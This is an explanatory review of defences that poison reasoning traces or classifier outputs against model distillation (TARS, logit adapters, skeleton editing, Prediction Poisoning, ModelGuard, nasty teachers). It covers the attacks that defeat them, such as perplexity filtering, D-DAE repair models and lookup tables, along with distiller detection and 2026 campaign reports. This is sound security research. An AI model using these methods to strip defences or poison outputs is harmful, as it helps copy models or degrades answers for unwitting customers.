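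TARS scored higher than antidistillation sampling on two measures of similarity to the original trace, one of wording and one of meaning. But TARS edits the original trace, while antidistillation sampling generates a new one. Even an undefended teacher would word a second solution differently, so part of the gap isn't caused by poisoning. A distiller can't calculate either measure anyway, because it doesn't have the original trace.

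Teacher accuracy stays constant however bad the trace becomes, because TARS starts after the teacher has finished and never deletes the final answer. On GSM8K, where traces are shorter, the teacher still scored 88.9% after up to 30 deletions, but the judge's average rating fell from 4.89 to 1.06, almost the lowest possible. Customers who want to check the reasoning therefore lose nearly all of its value, even though the final answer is unaffected.

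Deleting a few sentences can also make a trace misleading. If the teacher makes an error, writes "Wait, I made a mistake" and corrects itself, removing that sentence can leave the wrong step and the right one side by side with no explanation. Neither accuracy nor the student's score reflects this damage. Allouah and colleagues likewise argue that these two measures shouldn't be a defence's only goals.

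### The bound on detection

Hartman and colleagues also prove a limit on how different the edited text can be from clean text. They assume that each token depends only on the m tokens before it, and that every token the model can write always has a probability of at least γ. If the provider deletes k separate passages, chosen without regard to the content, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{edited}}\,\|\,P_{\text{clean}}\big)\ \le\ k\,m\log\frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

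A deletion can affect only the next m tokens, because later tokens no longer depend on the missing text. For each affected token, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1/γ, which adds at most log(1/γ) to the divergence. Multiplying by m tokens and k deletions gives the bound, km log(1/γ), which doesn't depend on the length of the deleted passages.

A result called Pinsker's inequality converts a divergence D into a limit on every possible test:

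$$\text{advantage}\le\sqrt{D/2}$$

The advantage is the share of poisoned samples a test flags minus the share of clean samples it flags by mistake. It can't exceed 1, so the inequality adds no further limit once D reaches 2.

The bound for TARS is far above that level under any realistic assumptions. With five deletions, m = 100 and γ = 0.01, it is about 2,300. Real models draw on much longer text and give many tokens far smaller probabilities, which would raise the bound further. The bound grows in proportion to the number of deletions, but it doesn't show that even one deletion is hard to detect.

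TARS also chooses its deletions by reading the trace, which adds another term to the bound, the mutual information I(X; S) between the trace X and the choice of deletions S. This term could be large because TARS picks sentences by fixed rules, so the trace completely determines the choice. With 50 sentences and ten deletions, the term could be as high as 23. Hartman and colleagues suggest that it is small because expressions of doubt and planning have little to do with the prompt, but X in the formal proof is the trace, not the prompt.

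The proof also compares the edited trace with clean text of the same length, so it does not account for length as a clue to poisoning. Ten deletions shorten traces by 22% on average.

### From one trace to a corpus

Even a small difference in each trace can become obvious in a large collection. Suppose a better defence had a KL divergence of 0.01 per trace. By Pinsker's inequality, no test could have an advantage above √0.005, or about 0.07, on a single trace, so a test that wrongly flagged 5% of clean traces would catch at most about 12% of poisoned ones.

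Divergences add up across independent traces. At 0.01 per trace, fifty traces have a total divergence of 0.5, and the limit on the test's advantage, which is the square root of half the total, rises to 0.5. At 200 traces, far fewer than the thousands distillers usually collect, the limit reaches 1 and no longer excludes perfect detection.

A high limit permits detection without proving that a good test exists. Whether one does depends on how the texts differ. For example, suppose that some measurable feature of a trace follows a normal distribution, and that poison shifts its average by 0.14 standard deviations. The divergence is again 0.01 per trace, and the advantage of the best test can be calculated exactly:

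| Traces | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Best test in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | No limit | 0.97 |

A distiller in this example couldn't tell which traces were poisoned, but it could be almost certain that some were.

Training a student and measuring its accuracy is itself a test for poison, which limits how well any defence can hide poison in a whole collection. If no test had an advantage above 0.05 on the full collection, a student trained on the poisoned version could score at most five points lower, on average, than one trained on the clean version. To lower average accuracy by 20 points, the provider has to accept that some test will have an advantage of at least 0.2. Spread over 5,000 traces, the divergence this requires can be as small as 0.000016 per trace, so effective poison can in principle be practically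 undetectable in any single trace, though not in the whole collection.

All of these tests assume that the distiller knows what clean outputs look like. If the provider poisons every response, the distiller may have no clean sample. Responses from before the defence began might serve as a baseline, but providers change their models often, and a new model may write shorter traces for reasons unrelated to poisoning. A student's poor performance could likewise come from poisoning, a weak teacher or a badly chosen training method.

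Some signs of poisoning are suspicious even without a clean sample for comparison. TARS removes expressions of doubt first, so at high settings a distiller might receive thousands of traces in which a reasoning model almost never wrote "wait" or revised a conclusion.

### Recovering deleted reasoning

TARS may be better at making poison hard to undo than at making it hard to detect. A distiller can filter out added gibberish, but it might have no way to restore the sentences TARS removes, even if it knows that every trace is missing ten.

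An adversary may still be able to infer what TARS removes. At low settings, TARS leaves most of the calculations in place, and a language model could write plausible plans and checks to connect them. The reconstruction model that Zhang and colleagues trained had much less to work from. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) gives an example in which a trace reconstructed without the original is organised much like it. Hartman and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack, which is a more serious threat to TARS than asking the teacher again.

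Reinforcement learning is another possible remedy. If a student gets more answers right when it checks its work, it could relearn the habit of checking from its own attempts. Whether this would happen after training on TARS traces is also unknown.

### Logit adapters

Two other defences try to keep poisoned text fluent, and both have faced fewer adaptive tests than TARS:

| Distiller's method | TARS | Logit adapters | Skeleton editing |
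|---|---|---|---|
| Asking again | No gain | No test | No test |
| Filtering | No gain from removing loops | Partial recovery | No test |
| Rewriting or reconstruction | No test | No test | No test |
| Reinforcement learning | No test | No test | No test |

The adapter in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, by Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, adds a learned correction to the teacher's raw token scores. During training, a proxy student takes a temporary step that makes it worse at predicting the teacher's traces. The adapter then learns to move the teacher's probabilities towards those of the worsened proxy, mainly at points where the proxy is uncertain.

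Two restrictions limit visible damage. The protective part of the training uses only the worsened proxy's 50 most likely tokens, so it doesn't promote very unlikely ones. Other loss terms penalise the adapter for moving too far from the teacher's normal predictions.

Protecting the text and keeping it useful can pull the adapter in opposite directions. If g_u is the gradient for usefulness and g_a the gradient for protection, training uses the combined gradient g_u + λg_a, with

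$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \kappa-\frac{\langle g_u,g_a\rangle}{\lVert g_a\rVert^2}\right).$$

The fraction measures how much of the protective change the usefulness update already makes. The minimum required is κ, set to 0.5, and λ makes up any shortfall. If the fraction is 0.2, λ is 0.3. If the usefulness update would undo protection, with a fraction of −0.4, λ rises to 0.9. At a fraction of 0.6, no correction is needed. Without this rule, a student scored 42.0% instead of 34.2% at similar teacher accuracy.

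At the three milder settings on GSM8K, the Llama-3.2-3B student scored about three to four points lower with the adapter than with antidistillation sampling, averaged over three runs. The untrained student scored 43.5% in a single run, below the trained student's average with the adapter at each of these settings, so even a distiller that did nothing about the poison gained from the traces.

The adapter's traces were also more fluent. With both teachers near 80% accuracy, GPT-4o mini gave them an average score of 87.5 out of 100, compared with 64.5 for traces from antidistillation sampling. In a blind manual check of 50 problems, Dao and colleagues found that 36 of the adapter's traces and 31 of those from antidistillation sampling were correct, consistent and complete. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the check didn't include undefended traces.

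Fluency didn't protect the adapter from a simple filter. In the one adaptive test, the distiller discarded the fifth of the traces with the highest perplexity, as measured by the untrained student. These are the student's scores before and after filtering, from single runs:

| Teacher accuracy | Student under logit adapter | Student under antidistillation sampling |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 55.5% → 56.4% | 61.0% → 59.6% |
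| About 84% | 50.8% → 54.0% | 55.7% → 56.7% |
| About 79% | 47.3% → 51.8% | 50.4% → 50.0% |
| About 65% | 34.2% → 44.6% | 38.6% → 41.3% |

The filter helped the distiller more against the adapter than against antidistillation sampling at every setting, and at the two strongest settings it reversed the ranking of the defences. It probably missed antidistillation sampling's outputs because their long repetitions lower perplexity. Outputs that a language model rates as highly fluent may therefore still be detectable with a statistical test that takes little compute.

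The adapter also leaves some visible faults. Two of the published examples, generated at different strengths, contain the stray word "absurd". A single occurrence in a trace looks like an accident, but if the adapter produces the word unusually often, a distiller could notice by counting words across the collected traces.

Dao and colleagues say they didn't test paraphrasing, selecting traces with an answer checker, or larger training budgets. The protection also depends on the student model. For Qwen2.5-3B, the adapter and antidistillation sampling were about equal at the milder settings, but antidistillation sampling was clearly stronger when the teacher's accuracy fell to 65%.

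### Reasoning skeleton editing

*Answer-then-Edit* edits finished traces, changing far more of the text than TARS does. A small language model first reduces the trace to a skeleton, which lists short claims and the dependencies between them. A program then merges neighbouring claims into blocks of up to four, which blurs the order of the steps. Finally, the teacher turns the blocks back into prose, under instructions to use dense, technical wording that is less clear to non-specialists and not to give a full derivation.

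On GSM8K, this lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 66.3% to 19.0% and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 74.2% to 11.2%. On MMLU-Pro, where TARS had no effect, the Llama student's score fell from 30.1% to 9.0%. Each stage lowered the Llama student's GSM8K score further. Joining the skeleton's claims without other changes gave 44.3%, rewriting them as technical prose gave 24.5%, and merging them before rewriting gave 19.0%.

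As with TARS, the teacher's accuracy can't change, because the procedure copies the original answer to the end of each trace. A language model judge rated a tenth of the traces for naturalness, and their average rating was at most 6.2% below that of the originals, which is surprising for text that is supposed to be hard to follow.

A published example makes the result even harder to explain. The problem asks how many paws are on the ground when six dogs stand on two legs and six on four. The edited trace multiplies 6 by 2 and 6 by 4 and adds the results to get 36, in plain English and in the usual order. The teacher seems not to have followed most of its instructions. If such traces are typical, they explain the high ratings but not why students trained on them do so badly. If they aren't typical, the example is weak evidence of what most users would see.

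*Answer-then-Edit* trained its students on the edited traces without first trying to repair them, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much a distiller could recover. Asking again should help little, since every new response would go through the same editing. Using another model to rewrite the traces is a more promising attack. That model could split the merged steps and reorder them, and in the dog example it would already have every intermediate result.

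## What happened to earlier poisoning defences

TARS, logit adapters and skeleton editing are too new for outsiders to have spent much effort attacking them. Poisoning defences for image classifiers are older. Between about 2019 and 2024, researchers published several ways to poison a classifier's outputs, and others worked out how to undo them.

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, and a commercial service may return a probability for every class. A distiller can send in thousands of unlabelled pictures and train a student model to match the returned probabilities. These probabilities contain more information than the top class alone, so early defences altered them.

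### Prediction Poisoning

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, first measured how easy this copying was. With 50,000 queries, a student reached 99.1% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits), compared with the teacher's 99.4%. On CUB200 (photographs of 200 bird species), the student reached 65.1%, compared with the teacher's 80.4%. Earlier defences had rounded or hidden some of the probabilities, which did little to prevent copying on simple datasets. On CIFAR10 (small pictures in ten classes), a student that saw only the top class lost just 0.2 points.

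Their own defence alters the probabilities so that the student's weights move in the wrong direction. Let y be the list of class probabilities, and let each row of a matrix G be the gradient of a proxy student's log-probability for one class. A training step on y then moves the weights in the direction Gᵀy. The provider looks for altered probabilities ỹ that turn this direction as far as possible:

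$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \left\lVert \frac{G^{\top}\tilde y}{\lVert G^{\top}\tilde y\rVert}-\frac{G^{\top}y}{\lVert G^{\top}y\rVert}\right\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\tilde y-y\rVert_1\le\epsilon$$

The limit ε applies to the sum of the absolute changes, which can be at most 2. Solving this exactly is hard, so the provider finds the single class whose gradient differs most from the true one and shifts as much probability to it as ε allows. Suppose that "truck" is the most misleading class for two pictures of cats, and that ε is 0.9 (the numbers are invented):

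| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident prediction, before | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Confident prediction, after | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Unsure prediction, before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Unsure prediction, after | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |

Only the unsure prediction changes its top class, which probably explains why the defence hurt the distiller much more than it hurt customers. A teacher is usually confident about the kind of picture it trained on, and its usefulness was tested on such pictures. In the strongest attack, the distiller instead sent unrelated photographs from a large public collection. On CUB200, the defence lowered the student's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and the teacher's by about two points. On MNIST, the student's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 69.8% and the teacher's by less than one point.

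Orekondy and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence, which few developers of language-model defences have done. On CIFAR10, they changed the student's architecture and optimiser, and sent each image to the teacher several times, with and without cropping and flipping it. The most effective attack was to discard the probabilities and train on the top class. The student still finished nine points below its undefended accuracy, because some of the top classes were wrong too. The same attack defeated a variant of the defence that never changed the top class, restoring up to all of the student's undefended accuracy.

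Both attacks and defences then improved. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) introduced a stronger attack that needs only the top class, and tested it against Prediction Poisoning. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) proposed a defence that pushed the student's gradients further from their original direction.

### D-DAE and ModelGuard

In D-DAE, an attack that Chen, Guan and colleagues published in 2023, the distiller tries to restore the poisoned probabilities to their clean values instead of discarding them. The distiller trains small "shadow" classifiers and runs a known defence on their outputs to get pairs of clean and poisoned predictions. These pairs are used to train a generative network to turn poisoned predictions back into clean ones. A separate detector identifies which defence the provider is using.

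*Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes an attack with the same two parts. Its detector learns how each defence changes the overall distribution of outputs, so the distiller doesn't need a clean sample from the teacher. The paper reports accuracy gains of up to 82.42% against four defences, and promising results against unknown defences in commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++.

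Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, ran D-DAE against Prediction Poisoning with the top class left unchanged and ε set to 1. These are the student's accuracies under different treatments of the outputs:

| Dataset | Clean outputs | Poisoned outputs | Top class only | After D-DAE | After lookup-table attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.0% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 80.2% | 82.8% |
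| CUB200 | 71.3% | 49.9% | 49.1% | 60.9% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR100 | 66.0% | 59.4% | 55.5% | 63.1% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR10 | 87.3% | 83.6% | 83.5% | 84.8% | 87.2% |

D-DAE recovered about five sixths of the lost accuracy on Caltech256, which contains pictures of everyday objects, and between a third and just over a half on the other datasets. The last column shows a stronger attack devised by Tang and colleagues. The distiller runs the defence on many possible clean predictions and records the results in a lookup table. For each poisoned prediction it receives, it averages the clean predictions that would have produced it. This cancelled Prediction Poisoning almost completely. Adaptive Misinformation, which poisons only queries that look unusual, did no better, with the student reaching 82.8% on Caltech256.

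However, the lookup-table result is a worst case, because Tang and colleagues kept the table small by sampling near the true clean predictions, which a real distiller wouldn't have. The D-DAE column is a better guide to what a distiller could have achieved in practice.

Both attacks work because different clean predictions usually lead to different poisoned ones, so the distiller can work out the clean prediction from the poisoned one. ModelGuard-S, a version of ModelGuard, prevents this by merging similar predictions. For each top class, it keeps an ordered list of predictions it has already released. If a new prediction is within ε of any entry, the customer gets the first such entry instead. Otherwise, ModelGuard-S releases the prediction unchanged and adds it to the list.

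With ε = 0.4, suppose the first "cat" prediction was (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). Later predictions of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) would both come back as (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). The distiller can't tell which of the three the teacher actually made. Tang and colleagues express this as a lower bound on the error of any restoration method:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Y_{\text{restored}}-Y\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{NC}{2\pi e}\exp\!\Big(\frac{2}{NC}\,h(Y\mid \hat Y)\Big)$$

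N is the number of predictions and C is the number of classes. The conditional entropy h(Y | Ŷ) measures how uncertain someone who has seen the released predictions Ŷ remains about the clean predictions Y. The bound doesn't depend on how the distiller restores the clean predictions, so a better method can't get below it.

The other version, ModelGuard-W, assumes the distiller will make little attempt to restore the original probabilities, and it returns the most misleading probabilities it can. The next table compares a passive distiller with the best of the attacks Tang and colleagues tried.

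| Defence | Caltech256, passive | Caltech256, best attack | CUB200, passive | CUB200, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 83.0% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 66.2% | 82.8% | 49.9% | 71.2% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.0% | 80.8% | 32.1% | 67.7% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 75.2% | 53.0% | 55.6% |
| Top class only | 72.5% | 75.8% | 49.1% | 53.3% |

ModelGuard-W is clearly the best defence against a passive distiller, and ModelGuard-S is among the weakest. The order reverses against the best attack, so a provider that had tested only with passive distillers would have chosen the wrong defence.

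ModelGuard-S protects the teacher about as well as sending only the top class, but it also gives customers a rough idea of how confident the teacher is. They can use this to spot pictures that belong to none of the classes, which the top class alone can't help with. At the setting in the table, this worked acceptably in most cases. The defences that lasted were therefore the ones that withheld information, and their protection was modest. On CIFAR10, where the top class is enough to copy the teacher, ModelGuard-S lowered the student's accuracy by only two or three points.

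The fixed order of the list also matters. Tang and colleagues tested a version that always returned the nearest entry, so an answer could change as the list grew. When a distiller asked the same 50,000 questions twice on Caltech256, 2,335 answers changed, and averaging the two answers reduced the error on those by about a third. Too few answers changed to affect the student much, but the result shows that repeating questions can reveal hidden information when a defence's answers change.

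This exchange includes no independent attack on ModelGuard-S. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't build a complete lookup table and that they tested only image classification.

### The nasty teacher

A second exchange began with a defence built into the teacher's weights. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, trained what they called a nasty teacher, which classifies pictures correctly but gives misleading probabilities to the wrong classes. The loss is

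$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}-\omega\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{nasty}}\,\|\,P_{\text{normal}}\big).$$

DOGe later used a loss of the same form, with a proxy student in place of the normally trained copy. Here ω sets the strength, and τ is a temperature that softens both sets of probabilities. The resulting teacher often gives high probabilities to several classes at once, such as "bird" and "dog".

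All the teachers in these results use the ResNet-18 architecture:

| Dataset and student | Teacher, normal → nasty | Student without a teacher | Student of normal teacher | Student of nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small plain network | 95.1% → 94.6% | 86.6% | 87.8% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ShuffleNetV2 | 77.4% → 77.4% | 71.2% | 74.2% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 77.4% → 77.4% | 69.1% | 73.1% | 3.5% |
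| Tiny-ImageNet, ShuffleNetV2 | 58.7% → 57.8% | 55.7% | 58.1% | 23.2% |

The nasty teacher is nearly as accurate as the normal one, and one student's accuracy collapses when it is trained on the nasty teacher's outputs. But every student also had the correct label for each picture, and students trained on the labels alone did almost as well as those with a normal teacher. A normal teacher could add only four points to the MobileNetV2 student's accuracy, so a distiller who checked the result could use the labels alone and lose no more than that.

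Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, found two ways to learn from a nasty teacher. The first softens the probabilities with a very high temperature, which brings all the classes close together, and then mixes in the correct label y:

$$y_{\text{net}}=(1-\alpha)\,y+\alpha\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{nasty}}/\tau)$$

Here z_nasty is the teacher's list of raw scores. Suppose it gives a cat picture scores of 10 for cat, 9 for truck and 2 for dog. At a temperature of 4, typical for distillation, the probabilities are 0.52, 0.41 and 0.07, so the student learns that the cat is very similar to a truck. At a temperature of 50, they are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30. Mixing these equally with the correct label gives 0.68, 0.17 and 0.15, which almost removes the false peak for truck.

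Removing the poison may also have removed much of what the teacher knew, because these targets resemble ordinary labels with a little probability spread over the other classes. If a student trained on them only matched one trained without a teacher, it would have avoided the poison but learned nothing from the teacher. Jandial and colleagues themselves count distillation as successful only if the student does better with the teacher than without it.

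In their second method, the distiller uses the defence's own training procedure to train a new model that is accurate but disagrees with the nasty teacher, then another that disagrees with the first new model, and so on. Each model hides and exaggerates different classes. In a published example, the combined predictions of two such models look much like those of a normal teacher.

Jandial and colleagues report that their methods increased learning from a nasty teacher by up to 68.63%. If that means percentage points, the largest gain must have come from a student that had collapsed, like MobileNetV2 in the table, because the others could not have improved that much. They also used their findings to propose a stronger version of the defence. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) applied the idea to language models, adjusting Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B to mislead smaller students while keeping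 their own scores roughly unchanged.

### Poisoned photographs and artworks

People can also poison their photographs or paintings before posting them, by making small changes that viewers hardly notice but that interfere with training. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) describes two opposite ways of calculating these changes. Early methods were designed to make the trained model's loss as high as possible, but the changes needed are very hard to compute for a large network. A later method makes the training loss as low as possible by alternately training a stand-in model and adjusting the images. The aim is to make each picture so easy to fit that the model learns little about what it shows.

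*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, examines photographs that people poison to avoid being recognised. Hönig and colleagues (2025) examine the tools that artists use to protect their work from image generators. Libon and colleagues list these tools, along with defences against jailbreaks and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), among the defences that looked effective until stronger attackers adapted to them.

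Both papers argue that timing puts the image's owner at a disadvantage. The owner has to choose the poison when the image goes online and can't update copies that others have saved, so a better poison developed later protects only images posted after that. Whoever trains on the image can wait and choose from all the methods that exist by the time they train, including ones the owner had no chance to test the poison against.

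The argument can also be written as a formula. Let 𝓕ₜ be the set of training and cleaning methods available at time t, and D̃ the published images. The best result the trainer can get is

$$\max_{A\in\mathcal F_t}\ \text{accuracy of method } A \text{ on } \tilde D.$$

This maximum can rise over time but never fall, because new methods are added while old ones stay available. The trainer may not even need to study the poison, since a new model developed for other reasons might be unaffected by it.

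Prediction Poisoning has the same problem. A distiller who stored its poisoned probabilities in 2019 could have used D-DAE to restore many of them in 2023 without querying the provider again.

### How language models differ

Once a distiller has saved poisoned text, the defender can no longer change it, just as with a poisoned photograph. Traces from antidistillation sampling that looked useless in 2025 became much more useful to distillers in 2026, when Libon and colleagues described their repair script.

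But a provider keeps producing new text, and a distiller that wants to copy its next model has to collect new text. Before then, the provider can respond to an attack by changing the poison or the service. Libon and colleagues note that many providers restricted access to token probabilities because of the risk of copying. This blocked all attacks that use those probabilities, at least for later models. Someone whose face is in an old photograph can't make a similar change, because the photograph still identifies them.

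Stolen capabilities also lose value faster than a face or an artist's style does. If the commercial advantage from copied responses halves every six months, poisoning that delays the distiller by a year removes three quarters of it. A one-month delay removes about 11%, and a one-week delay less than 3%. A provider could therefore reasonably use a defence that it expects to fail eventually, if the delay is long enough to justify what customers lose in the meantime.

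The history of image classifiers is a poor guide to how long such a delay would last. About four years passed between Prediction Poisoning and D-DAE, and 17 months between the first versions of the nasty teacher paper and *Distilling the Undistillable*. These gaps reflect when academics published an attack, but a company with a commercial reason to find one might need only days. The original Prediction Poisoning paper already included the simplest attack on the defence, training on the top class. Once the code for an attack is public, later distillers face almost no delay unless the provider has changed the defence.

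Distillers of image classifiers could fall back on training a student with the top class alone, which still gave 72.5% accuracy on Caltech256, compared with 83.0% from clean probabilities. The nearest equivalent for a reasoning model is to train on final answers alone, which usually teaches a student much less. This helps the provider, although reinforcement learning can make better use of known answers than fine-tuning does.

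The other difference, which helps the distiller, is that someone distilling a language model can ask the same questions as customers do. Prediction Poisoning did customers little harm, probably because they sent different kinds of pictures from the distiller. A language model provider can't rely on such a difference, which may be one reason why antidistillation sampling reduces the teacher's accuracy more than Prediction Poisoning did for a similar effect on the student.

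D-DAE also suggests an attack that researchers have hardly tested on language models. A distiller could run a published defence on an open model, collect clean and poisoned responses to the same questions, and train a model to repair the poisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a similar reconstruction model to expand summaries, but it had no poison to remove. Clean and poisoned text would match less closely than clean and poisoned probabilities, because one changed word can alter the rest of a response. Errors in the reasoning might also be impossible to reverse.

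Libon and colleagues warn that an overrated defence could do more harm than none, because companies and regulators might rely on it and neglect better protection. The risk is greatest when a provider believes it has stopped distillation but has only delayed it. A provider that knows the defence only delays distillation can plan a replacement and limit what it releases in the meantime.

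## Poisoning only suspected distillers

Most poisoning methods for language models make the service worse for customers because the provider applies them to every response. If the provider knew which accounts belonged to distillers, it could poison only those, and much more strongly. Suppose a method lowers the teacher's accuracy by 40 points. No provider could apply it to everyone, but if it reached only 1% of honest customers, the average loss across all honest customers would be 0.4 points. Ngo and Chattopadhyay designed style steering for this kind of use.

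The defence then works only if the provider's detector catches most of a distiller's queries. Style steering did little harm to student models when it affected up to half of their traces, so at least with that kind of poison, a distiller would keep nearly the full benefit of copying if the detector missed half of its queries. The distiller could also compare clean text from the undetected accounts with the poisoned text.

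### Early detectors for image classifiers

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, built a selective defence for image classifiers. They noticed that existing attacks sent the teacher pictures unlike those it had trained on, because the attackers had too few suitable pictures of their own. Someone copying a classifier of dog breeds might send it photographs of cats. A classifier is usually less confident about unfamiliar pictures, so the defence treats a query as suspicious if

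$$\max_i\, y_i\le\tau,$$

where yᵢ is the probability the teacher gives to class i and τ is a threshold. To make the signal clearer, Kariyappa and Qureshi also trained the teacher to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it saw unrelated pictures.

A second model answers the suspicious queries. Its training loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability it gives to the correct class, so it learns to avoid that class. The defence shifts gradually from the teacher's prediction to the second model's as the teacher's confidence falls.

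On Flowers-17, a set of flower photographs, this lowered the student's accuracy to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% under Prediction Poisoning, while the teacher scored about 91% with either defence. Honest users lost less than 0.5% accuracy across the experiments, but that figure applies to users whose pictures resemble the training data. A customer with a blurred photograph or a rare flower could receive a deliberately wrong answer because the teacher was unsure.

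On Caltech256, the lookup-table attack by Tang and colleagues undid almost all of the protection. The gradual shift may have helped the attack, since many of the altered answers would still contain part of the true prediction. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) criticises existing defences more broadly for relying on the limitations of particular attacks. A distiller that found more suitable pictures would no longer look suspicious.

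*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) examines each client's sequence of queries instead of single pictures. One common attack started with a few real pictures and made new ones by shifting each pixel by a fixed amount, a tenth of its range, so the distance between a picture and its altered copy was nearly always the same. Distances between an ordinary client's pictures roughly follow a normal distribution, and PRADA raises an alarm when a client's queries depart from that pattern. It detected all the earlier attacks with no false alarms.

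Kariyappa and Qureshi argued that PRADA would fail against a distiller who adapted to it, used real pictures from another collection or split the queries among several accounts. PRADA also requires the provider to store every client's past queries. A distiller of a language model can avoid both kinds of detector even more easily, because ordinary questions make good training data.

### The cost of false alarms

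Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of them flags 900. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 accounts, it flags 9,990 honest ones. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts then belong to distillers.

In general, if a share π of accounts belongs to distillers, and the detector flags a share t of those and a share f of the honest ones, then

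$$\text{share of flags that are correct}=\frac{t\pi}{t\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

Because π is so small here, catching more distillers hardly helps. Even if the detector caught all 1,000, only 9% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

| Honest accounts flagged | Number flagged in error | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
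| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

A second check with the original error rates would leave 810 distillers and about 100 honest accounts flagged, if the two checks made independent mistakes. They probably wouldn't, because a customer's work that looks unusual on one test will often look unusual on another.

The average loss of 0.4 points in the earlier example is therefore misleading. Almost ten thousand customers would lose 40 points each, and the provider couldn't explain why without revealing the defence. An honest customer can pass an identity check or appeal against a ban, but can't contest poisoning without knowing about it.

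A provider can also respond to suspicion without altering the answers. Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, proposed making the client's computer solve a puzzle before it can read a prediction, with harder puzzles for more suspicious querying. A false alarm delays the customer but leaves the answer correct. The added computing expense may be too small to stop a well-funded distiller, however.

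### What providers and agencies report

AI companies have described campaigns with far more than the 1,000 distillers' accounts in the example. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had produced more than 16 million exchanges. The company attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, all based in China. One intermediary reportedly ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests.

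In the same month, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts designed to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces. It also claims to use real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance". That sounds like selective poisoning, but Google doesn't explain the method or report how much any student model's performance fell.

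The campaigns in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are larger. They involve seven companies based in China. These are the company's own counts, for the five with published totals:

| Company named | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
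| Moonshot | May–July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | – |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Some distillation operations send very few queries per account. At its peak, the Alibaba operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 each, which a volume limit might catch. The Xiaomi operation averaged about 13 per account per day. The Moonshot operation sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six per account per day, which is less than many honest customers send.

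The content of the queries may not identify distillers either. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded requests from its own customers to Claude, showed them Claude's responses and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. If so, the requests were ordinary because customers had written them for their own purposes. Poisoning the responses to those accounts would also have harmed the customers, who believed they were using a Moonshot model. SenseTime reportedly bought saved conversations from data vendors, so part of its data came from queries it had never sent.

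The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI support the general accusation. In joint advisory AA26-251A, issued on 8 September 2026, they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The targeted models include versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "core" of the companies' AI development strategy.

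These reports leave much uncertain. Anthropic attributes campaigns to particular companies using IP addresses, payment patterns and request metadata that outsiders can't inspect. It also has a commercial interest in the issue, and in its February post it cited the campaigns to argue for export controls. The agencies' agreement makes the reports somewhat more credible, but the agencies probably relied at least partly on the providers' records. Fortune (2026) noted that the line between theft and standard industry practice is unclear. Readers also can't judge the detectors' accuracy from the published figures, which omit campaigns that escaped detection and legitimate accounts flagged by mistake.

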